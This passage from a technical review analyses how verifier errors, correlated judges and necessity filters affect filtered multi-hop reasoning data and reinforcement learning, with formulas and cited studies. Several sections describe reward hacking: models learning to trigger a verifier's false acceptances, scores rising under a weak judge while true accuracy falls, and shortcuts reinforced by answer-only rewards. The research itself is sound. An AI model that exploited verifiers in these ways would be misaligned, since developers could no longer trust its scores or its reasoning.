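The filter removes a larger share of long chains than of short ones, and the long chains it keeps are less reliable than the short ones it keeps. If a dataset starts with equal numbers of two-, four- and eight-hop chains, the eight-hop chains fall from a third of the set to 17%, and a quarter of those that remain are faulty.

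The verifier accepts 19.6% of faulty four-hop chains but only 11.0% of faulty eight-hop chains, because a longer chain gives it more chances to reject, sometimes for the wrong reason. Longer accepted chains are still more likely to be faulty, because a larger share of long chains is faulty to begin with and the verifier accepts a smaller share of the sound ones.

False acceptance lowers the share of kept chains that are sound, while false rejection mainly increases the share of sound chains that are lost. For eight-hop chains, halving false acceptance to 15% raises the sound share of kept chains from 74.8% to 86.3% but doesn't change how many sound chains are rejected. Halving false rejection to 5% cuts the share of sound chains rejected from 57% to 34% but raises the sound share of kept chains only to 75.9%. A formula in *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) explains why. Acceptance multiplies the odds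 that an item is sound by (1 − r)/a, where r is the false rejection rate and a is the false acceptance rate. In the example this multiplier is 3, so a hop's odds go from 9:1 to 27:1. Eliminating false rejections would raise the multiplier only to 3.33.

A system can also rewrite a rejected step instead of discarding the chain, as SAFE does. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives the chance that a step is sound after one round of checking:

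p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cg

Here p is the chance that the step was sound to start with, f the false-alarm rate, b the chance that a needless correction breaks a sound step, c the share of faulty steps caught, and g the chance that a correction fixes a faulty step. With p = 0.9, f = 0.1, c = 0.7, g = 0.6 and b = 0.2, p′ is 0.924. The share of sound eight-step chains rises from 43% to 53%, which is well below the filter's 74.8%, but the system keeps every chain. With the other values unchanged, checking would lower the share of sound chains if b exceeded 0.47.

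### When the filter tests necessity

A necessity filter keeps a question only if the model fails after every deletion, so its errors combine differently. If the model is too weak to find a second route, it makes a bypassable hop look necessary. A needed hop can also look unnecessary because the model remembers or guesses the answer.

If each hop in a four-hop question has a 20% chance of being bypassable, only 41% of such questions need every hop. The invented rates below show what happens when the testing model gets better at finding routes and also knows more.

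| Testing model | Misses a second route | Remembers or guesses | Kept questions that need every hop | Good questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 5% | 61.0% | 18.5% |
| Strong | 10% | 30% | 86.9% | 76.0% |

A better support verifier can reduce both kinds of error at once. Here, the stronger model produces a much cleaner set of questions but rejects three-quarters of the good ones.

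Assuming the errors are independent probably overstates that loss. A model that remembers the final answer to a question will still answer correctly after each of the four deletions, so its errors are concentrated in the questions it knows. If all 30% came from remembered final answers, the filter would lose 30% of the good questions instead of 76%. Inventing new names, as Tao and colleagues did, should reduce this part of the loss.

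Errors from guessing compound more like the formula. With m equally likely candidates and independent guesses, a good k-hop question passes with probability (1 − 1/m)ᵏ, so a two-hop comparison with two candidates would pass a quarter of the time. Yu and colleagues avoided these rejections by letting the model decline to answer, though this risked keeping some bypassable questions.

The finished LongVidSearch set has 1,839 two-hop, 718 three-hop and 443 four-hop questions. A filter like this would produce that mix, but GPT-5.2, which wrote the questions, may simply have written fewer with more hops.

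### When errors fall on the same items

Real verifier errors tend to cluster rather than occur independently, which makes their combined effect harder to calculate. *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), shows this clustering within single chains. Mathematically trained annotators graded 1,860 steps from 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was correct.

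The scores reported for GPT-5 as a verifier imply that it accepted at most about 94% of sound steps. If its errors were independent, it would have accepted at most 59% of sound solutions with nine steps, roughly the average length, but it accepted at least 86% of sound solutions. Length could explain the difference only if the sound solutions were just two or three steps long. GPT-5's false rejections of sound steps must therefore have been concentrated in relatively few solutions, or in solutions that also had real faults.

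This kind of bunching means the filter rejects fewer sound chains. If all the false rejections in the eight-hop example fell on the same chains, the filter would reject 10% of the sound ones instead of 57%. The true loss is probably between the two.

Bunching across verifiers is more harmful, because a second verifier helps only if it catches errors the first one missed. Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey cites a measurement from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of statements and asked whether the first statement in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This is essentially the judgment a support verifier makes. The reference label was the majority vote of 100 people.

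Kohli marked each judge's errors and calculated how strongly they correlated between every pair of judges. With n judges and an average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

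Some of those shared errors may reflect ambiguous pairs rather than mistakes by the models. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and if all nine models chose the minority reading of a pair, they would all be counted as wrong. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity explains at most part of the problem.

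Newer judges do no better on this measure. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three of them equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Adjusting for each item's difficulty for weaker models hardly changed the correlation. This is evidence against one plausible explanation, that good judges all get the easy items right and so make their remaining errors on the same hard ones.

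The example shows how this affects a chain when a second verifier has the same error rates as the first and a hop must satisfy both. In the last row, the correlation of 0.56 applies separately to false acceptances and false rejections.

| Filter on eight-hop chains | Sound after filtering | Sound chains lost |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 74.8% | 57.0% |
| Two verifiers, independent errors | 90.7% | 81.5% |
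| Two verifiers, correlated errors | 80.9% | 70.0% |

The correlated verifier provides well under half of the expected improvement in reliability. But it discards fewer sound chains than an independent one would, because it often rejects the same ones as the first verifier.

Each additional verifier helps less than the one before. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) explains why. Some faults are easy to catch and others fool nearly every verifier of a given type, so the faults that survive the first check are also the most likely to survive the next. In Han's example, half of the answers are wrong at the start, each verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and the correlation between verifiers is 0.3. If the verifiers were independent, 0.2% of the answers accepted by all five would be wrong. With the correlation, 4.7% are wrong, about 20 times as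 many.

Adding more verifiers of the same type can't remove faults that all of them miss. Let B be the share of faulty hops that no verifier of that type catches. Assuming no false rejections, the sound share of accepted hops can't exceed (1 − e) / (1 − e + eB), however many verifiers are added. With e = 0.1 and B = 0.1, the limit is 98.9% for one hop and 91.5% for an eight-hop chain.

Han also shows that adding verifiers can make the accepted set worse when they reject many right answers. In one case, the share of accepted answers that are sound peaks at 78.7% with five verifiers and falls to 62.3% with twenty, because deceptive wrong answers make up more of the set that passes every verifier. These results come from theory and simulated data, so they show that correlation can cause this effect but not how large it is in a real pipeline.

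### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

A verifier's error rates also depend on who wrote the chain. Gupta and Joshi's survey attributes this result to *Variation in Verification* (2025), in which Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models check one another's answers without an answer key. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared the generators only on problems that each had got wrong at least once, so the drop isn't just due to the stronger model failing on different problems.

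Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes. A strong model that misses a case early on tends to reason consistently from its mistake, so the result reads like a correct solution. Most of the verifiers tested had more trouble catching the stronger models' errors, and Pandit and colleagues saw something similar with stronger verifiers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught errors most easily when they came from Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators, and least easily when they came from Gemini.

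False rejections depend more on the problem. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that a verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems.

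Suppose a verifier filters four-hop chains. The stronger generator makes half as many faulty hops, but the verifier's false-acceptance rate rises from 32% to 83%, as it did for Qwen2.5-72B. The false-rejection rate stays at 10%.

| Generator | Faulty hops | False acceptance | Sound before filtering | Sound after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 10% | 32% | 65.6% | 85.6% |
| Stronger | 5% | 83% | 81.5% | 82.7% |

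The filter barely improves the stronger generator's chains, though it throws out a third of the sound ones, and the weaker generator ends up with the cleaner set. This example applies error rates for whole mathematics solutions to individual hops, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But Zhou and colleagues observed a similar effect directly. On a group of fairly easy problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered their answers and by 2.5 points afterwards.

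The models in that study are old, and a current verifier would probably catch far more of Qwen3-32B's errors. But current generators are also stronger, so an old measurement of a verifier is a poor guide to how well it will check a new generator's chains.

### Choosing verifiers and measuring their errors

Asking the same verifier again is the easiest way to add a vote, but probably the least useful. Pandit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from taking the majority of up to 16 judgments from gpt-oss-20B at its lowest reasoning setting. A single judgment at the highest setting raised the model's score from 59.7 to 70.9 out of 100.

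Trying new answers to the same question may not help either, because a checker that can't parse one correct answer will often fail on the next. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how a rule-based checker's errors cluster when a model answers one question several times. Gupta and Joshi give the correlation as 0.53 across eight answers, though question difficulty may account for part of it. By the formula above, eight answers then give about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones.

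Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that filtering answers with a verifier improved accuracy least when models checked their own answers and most when the verifier came from a different model family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's. Gains were also smaller for factual questions than for mathematics and logic, since checking a fact without a source takes the same knowledge as recalling it. A verifier for multi-hop questions can avoid that problem if it has the source passages.

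Two judges from different companies are not necessarily independent. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. The average between frontier judges and small open ones was only 0.07, partly because small judges make more errors. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.88 to 3.83 independent judges, but its majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

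A different kind of check, such as exact text matching, a theorem prover or a search for a second source, seems more promising than another language model. Han recommends this too, but the only way to find out whether it works in a given pipeline is to compare the errors.

That requires people to check a random sample of both accepted and rejected chains. Suppose the four-hop filter above receives 1,000 chains, accepts 498 and rejects 502. An audit of 100 accepted chains would find about 86 sound ones, but it would not show how many sound chains the filter rejected. An audit of 100 rejected chains would find about 45 sound ones. Scaled up to all 1,000 chains, these results give about 430 sound chains accepted and 226 rejected, so the filter rejects 34% of sound chains and accepts 20% of faulty ones. With samples of 100, the two audited shares could be off by 7 to 10 percentage points.

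In the pipelines described earlier, people checked only the questions that WebDetective and LongVidSearch accepted, so those audits don't measure how many good questions the filters rejected. For SAFE, people checked only the flagged questions, which leaves the number of bad ones it kept unknown. Measuring both errors requires a sample of accepted and rejected questions for each number of hops, because both error rates change with chain length.

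Publishing both rates also exposes a verifier that accepts almost everything, as the weakest ones tested on *Hard2Verify* did. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the generator's own outputs, and Han adds a cheap test for correlation. Run the verifier twice on the generator's known faults, and let m₁ be the share it accepts on one run and m₂ the share it accepts on both. The correlation is then

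ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁))

If the verifier accepts 30% of the faults on each run and 9% on both runs, its errors are uncorrelated and a second run is worth paying for. If it accepts 27% on both, the correlation is 0.86 and the money would be better spent on a different verifier.

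## What a model learns from data passed by an imperfect verifier

A verifier's errors can reach a model through imitation or reinforcement learning. In imitation, developers use the verifier to filter a set of reasoning chains and train the model to reproduce the ones that pass. The model learns the faults in any chain the verifier wrongly accepts, and it never trains on the chains the verifier rejects. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, the verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A rejection counts against the answer, and random errors can partly cancel out over many answers.

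### Copying filtered examples

In the independent-error example from the previous section, 13.5% of the accepted four-hop chains and 25.2% of the accepted eight-hop chains are still faulty. A model that copied them perfectly would write faulty chains at the same rates, and more data from the same filter wouldn't help.

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, studied filtering in programming, where a solution has to pass several tests much as a chain has to pass several hop checks. Language models wrote the problems, solutions and tests. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 accepted solutions and 70,000 public ones, keeping these numbers fixed so that the results depend on which solutions passed, not how many.

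Requiring a solution to pass two tests instead of one raised accuracy by 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it again. The stricter filters removed more of the hard problems. In a separate experiment, raising the share of hard problems from 20% to 40% improved accuracy by 6 points. A strict filter can therefore hurt accuracy more by removing hard problems than it helps by removing errors. Filters that check each hop run the same risk, since they remove a larger share of long chains than of short ones.

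Many of the rejected solutions were probably fine. When junior programmers wrote new tests for a sample, 49% of the solutions that had failed the original tests passed the new ones. In most programming languages, accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests also worked better than requiring them to pass every test. The benefit depended on good tests, since on a difficult benchmark, lowering the pass mark to 70% gained about a point with the better tests and lost half a point with the weakest. A lower pass mark may not help with reasoning chains at all, because a chain with one false link doesn't establish its answer, while a program that fails one test in five can still be mostly right.

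The correctness of the training solutions still mattered. For 41,000 problems, Gureja and colleagues compared training on solutions that passed most of their tests with training on solutions that failed nearly all of them. The model trained on the better solutions was 3 points more accurate. That is a small difference for such a large change in the data, though the public solutions in the training mix probably reduced it.

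Studies of reasoning chains find a similarly modest effect. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% after training on chains with right answers, 50.3% after training on chains with wrong answers, and 50.0% after training on both. *Hint Tuning* (2026) argues for keeping chains with wrong answers, because filtering them out left only 421 of 1,000 chains and removed mostly long attempts at hard problems. Its comparison of filtered and unfiltered data therefore changed the size of the dataset as well as its quality.

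A chain with a wrong answer may contain mostly sound steps, which would explain why a model still learns something from it. A chain can also reach the right answer by a wrong method. *EntroCoT* (2026) gives the example of a chain that uses the geometric mean formula when the question asks for an arithmetic mean. If all the numbers are the same, the answer is still right, and a filter that checks only answers lets the wrong method into the training data.

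### Filtered multi-hop chains

Maram, Gunaratna and colleagues (2025), in *PathFinder*, filtered multi-hop chains by their steps and measured the effect on a trained model. Qwen2.5-72B wrote several chains for each of 8,000 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and the researchers kept one chain per question for training. They compared three ways of choosing it:

| How they chose the chain | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
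|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain with the right final answer | 71.4% | 28.0% | 39.3% |
| The same, but with every intermediate answer right | 71.9% | 29.0% | 39.2% |
| The same, then a language model judges the steps | 75.0% | 32.1% | 39.7% |

The percentages are the share of 1,000 questions per dataset that a trained 7-billion-parameter model answered exactly correctly. The judge checked both support and need. It discarded chains with unsupported or illogical steps, then preferred the remaining chain with the fewest redundant and irrelevant steps.

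Judging the steps raised scores by about 3 points on the two datasets that supplied the training questions. On HotpotQA, which supplied none, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Maram and colleagues did not measure how often the judge was wrong. They also used the same model to write the chains and to judge them, which the previous section showed works poorly.

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) used a step verifier to build pairs of better and worse steps, then trained a search agent to prefer the better ones. The verifier had learned from 31,728 chains that another language model had labeled for logic and evidence. The agent averaged 34.5% over five benchmarks when trained on the verifier's pairs, and 32.7% when the pairs depended only on the final answer. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the five, the scores were 12.5% and 12.3%, respectively.

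Kim and colleagues kept chains that contained a faulty step, because an agent can recover by searching again. A clean training set has a drawback here, even if the verifier makes no mistakes. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) describes a retriever that learned to find the next passage for MuSiQue questions from histories containing only gold passages. In use, it found a missing gold passage 67% of the time when its history was clean and 28% of the time when the history contained a wrong passage. Some of the cases with a wrong passage were harder anyway, and deleting the wrong passages from the same histories raised the success rate only from 20.8% to 32.1%. But by the fourth step of a four-hop question, 89% of the unfinished histories contained a wrong passage, so the retriever rarely had the kind of clean history it was trained on.

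### Why the sign of J matters

In reinforcement learning, the effect of random errors depends mainly on one number. Let a be the false-acceptance rate and r the false-rejection rate, and suppose the verifier gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. Right answers then earn 1 − r on average, and wrong answers earn a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − r

A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has J = 0, and one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones has a negative J. J equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

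Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation σ. Answers with a positive result become more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the average doesn't change the gap between right and wrong answers, so after the division the expected gap is J/σ. If p is the model's probability of answering wrongly and η is the learning rate, then

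rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, as long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If J is positive, p falls and the model learns. If J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall. If J is negative, p rises and wrong answers come to dominate. A model that never gets a question right can't learn it this way, because there is no right answer to reward.

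The theory therefore predicts that as long as J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change its final result. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 programming problems and flipping the verifier's verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of validation problems before training.

| J | False acceptance | False rejection | Solved after training |
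|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training changed direction at J = 0, as predicted, and a slightly negative J was enough to ruin the model. All the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. Many developers also penalize a model for moving far from its starting point. According to the same theory, training with that penalty settles at a level that depends on J, so verifier errors lower the final accuracy too.

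False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same J. The researchers explain this with their formulas for the late stages of training, but those formulas predict the opposite. The early stages fit the result better. For a problem the model solves 12.8% of the time, J/σ is 1.56 with only false rejections and 0.68 with only false acceptances, because rewarding so many wrong answers adds a lot of random variation.

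### J for a whole chain

Applying this to chains means treating a sound chain as a right answer and a faulty chain as a wrong one. In the independent-error example, J is 0.6 for a single hop and falls as the chain gets longer.

| Hops | Sound chains accepted | Faulty chains accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 81.0% | 26.1% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 65.6% | 19.6% | 0.46 |
| 8 | 43.0% | 11.0% | 0.32 |

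If J is positive for one hop, it stays positive for any number of hops, so training with this verifier would slow the model's learning but never make its reasoning worse. By the formula, learning starts at 44% of its speed with a perfect verifier for four hops and 37% for eight. Rewarding each hop separately would avoid this decline, since J would stay at 0.6 for every hop.

The formula also assumes very large groups. With eight chains per question, false rejections can leave a group with no sound chain that earns a reward. In the eight-hop example, 43% of the chains are sound and the verifier accepts 43% of those, so this would happen in about 20% of groups. With a perfect verifier, it would happen in about 1%.

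J can also change during training as the model becomes a stronger generator. With 10% false rejections and the false-acceptance rates that Zhou and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-72B, J would drop from 0.58 for the weaker generator to 0.07 for the stronger one. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured this effect directly during reinforcement learning.

### Are imperfect verifiers good enough?

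Experiments with faulty verifiers seem to disagree. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and reversed all the test results for a randomly chosen share of the groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within 1 point of the score from training with correct results. At 30%, it was 2 points lower. The samples were small, and the true drop at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points. At 40%, the score dropped substantially.

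Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, found that rejecting right answers hinders learning. They examined 226,000 mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were right. The false-rejection rate is a different measure, the share of all right answers that the checker rejects. Early in training, the checker found no right answer in the group for 50% of problems, while language models rechecking the answers put this at 35%. The model learned nothing from the problems where the checker had rejected every right answer.

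To reduce false rejections, the researchers added a small language model that rechecks any answer the checker rejects. Training with it raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for another. The training problems were known to cause false rejections, so the gain would probably be smaller with ordinary problems. For the first model, nearly all of the gain came from a benchmark that the researchers had built from answers that are hard to check.

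These findings are compatible, since both losses are a few points and the kinds of error are different. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors every time a question came up, so a reversed result was usually correct the next time. Reversing a whole group also preserves the comparisons within it, except for their direction. When errors affected 10% of individual answers instead, the best score fell by about 4 points, compared with 1 point for whole groups. The checker that Xu and colleagues studied kept rejecting the same forms of answer, so its errors don't average out with repetition.

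Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final score. Systematic errors that the model can't exploit for reward cause a gradual or limited loss. The most harmful errors are false acceptances that the model can learn to trigger, because training then reinforces whatever triggers them. In one controlled experiment they describe, such an error cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A low initial error rate offers little protection, since the rate rises once the model learns to trigger the errors.

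A real judge can fail in a similar way. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests. They ran each judge only once and did not establish what in the model's answers led the smaller one to overrate them.

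J also fails to predict some results with random errors. One Llama model in the survey collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4. A Qwen mathematics model improved by 21.4 points on a standard benchmark when its rewards were completely random, which makes J zero. Researchers disagree about why, and one suggestion is that the benchmark was in the model's training data. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so these results may not hold for models in general.

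### When a right answer counts as an error

All these experiments treat a right answer as the goal. If the goal is sound reasoning, a right answer reached through a faulty step is a false acceptance.

On the 2WikiMultiHopQA trajectories that Jeon and colleagues labeled by hand, a verifier that checked only the answer would accept essentially all the sound trajectories and about 26% of the faulty ones, for a J of 0.74. GPT-4.1-mini, which evaluated the reasoning itself, had a J of about 0.53. By this measure, checking the answer separates sound from faulty reasoning better than GPT-4.1-mini does, partly because the labels count every trajectory with a wrong answer as faulty.

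But the answer key's false acceptances aren't random, because a shortcut that works on a question earns the reward every time. Rad and colleagues also show that when several methods earn the same reward, GRPO tends to settle on the one that was most common at the start. Suppose a model reasons soundly 30% of the time, uses a successful shortcut 40% of the time, and is wrong the other 30%. Rewarding only the answer would then make the model more accurate while training it to use the shortcut.

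An imperfect hop check could reverse this. Suppose a chain now needs both a right answer and a pass from a verifier that accepts 66% of sound chains and 20% of shortcuts. The average reward is 0.28, so sound chains earn more than average and become more common, while the shortcut earns less and becomes rarer. But if the verifier always accepted this particular shortcut, the check would make things worse, because the shortcut would earn more than sound reasoning.

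### Rewards based on hops

Ji and colleagues used StepGap, their step checker, to train search agents. The agent earned 1 for a right final answer, plus a small reward for each step:

| StepGap's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| No gap in the evidence | +0.20 |
| Evidence relevant but not enough | −0.05 |
| Evidence irrelevant | −0.10 |
| Claim contradicted | +0.05 |

The next step earned 0.10 for a new search when evidence was lacking, or 0.15 for retracting a contradicted claim. It lost 0.15 for ignoring the problem. When the researchers penalized contradicted claims instead of giving a bonus for them, the agent wrote vaguer claims that were harder to check. With the bonus, contradictions became more common at first and then declined.

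The table gives the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over three runs. The full version uses all the rewards above.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.1% | 28.1% |
| Plus 0.20 for each step without a gap | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| Plus a different reward for each verdict | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Full version | 35.4% | 25.4% |

For Qwen, the full version gained 3.3 points. The paper also reports a gain of 5.6, but that compares single runs, and the answer-only run happened to score just 29.8%. For Llama, the full version did worse than rewarding only the answer. Ji and colleagues had tuned the reward sizes on Qwen.

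The checker was weak. Its reported scores imply a J of only 0.2 to 0.3 for a single step, so the theory predicts a positive but slow effect, which fits Qwen but not Llama. The simplest step reward hurt both models, which shows that reward design can matter as much as the checker's error rate. StepGap tests whether a step is supported but not whether it is needed, so a supported step that repeats an earlier one can earn the same 0.20 as a step the answer depends on.

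Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, built a reward that does consider need. Their model reads a long text and keeps a list of evidence, to which it can add passages, drop them, or explain how two of them fit together. A separate language model, which doesn't change during training, measures how much the list helps to predict the right answer. If ℓ(E) is the average negative log-probability per token of the right answer given evidence E, the value of the list is approximately

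V(E) = [ℓ(no evidence) − ℓ(E)] / ℓ(no evidence)

V is 0 if the evidence doesn't help and approaches 1 as the answer becomes certain. Adding a passage earns a reward for the immediate change in V. That alone would undervalue the first hop, which often helps only once the second is there, so each passage still on the list at the end earns a further reward:

credit(e) = V(final list) − V(final list without e), or 0 if this is negative

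This is leave-one-out deletion used as a reward. In the lighthouse example, suppose V is 0 with E1 alone, 0.3 with E2 alone and 0.8 with both. If the model adds E1 first, it gains nothing at that step but receives a credit of 0.5 (0.8 − 0.3) at the end.

The researchers trained three models on 9,000 questions, two-thirds of them from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The results below are for LongBench v2, a benchmark with long documents.

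| Model | Reward for the answer only | Best alternative that rewards finding the gold evidence | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 33.1% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.8% | 40.3% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.5% | 44.8% | 48.8% |

MAVEN beat the best alternative by 3.2 to 4.0 points and, unlike StepGap, helped Llama as well as Qwen. Gao and Marttinen also report that MAVEN kept more of the gold evidence and fewer distractors.

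The reward probably has the same weaknesses as other deletion tests, so duplicate passages receive no final credit and a fact that the scoring model has memorized receives too little. The reward also scores the listed passages, not what the model writes about them. A model that kept E1 and E2, wrote that Venn comes from Oslo and answered "Norway" would lose no reward for the false claim.

### The missing experiment

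A literature search found no study that measures both the errors of a hop or necessity filter and their effect on a model trained on the data it passes. The programming studies control the checker's errors but don't use multi-hop chains. Maram and colleagues and Kim and colleagues train on checked multi-hop chains but don't vary the checker's error rates. Ji and colleagues come closest, because they measured their checker against human labels and then trained with it, but they compared different rewards rather than different amounts of error.

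There is even less evidence about the effect of mistakes in judging whether a step is needed. Neither the study behind Dr. Free nor the one that trained small models on pruned mathematics chains traced what happened when its test was wrong.

The experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could start with chains that people had labeled hop by hop, then add false acceptances and false rejections at known rates. They would have to hold fixed the size of the training set and the mix of chain lengths, because Gureja and colleagues showed how much a filter can change a model just by removing hard problems. Some versions of the data would have random errors, and others would have the same error on every hop of a certain kind, such as dates or family relations. People would then grade the trained models' steps as well as their answers, since a model that had learned a shortcut could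 look successful if only its answers were graded.
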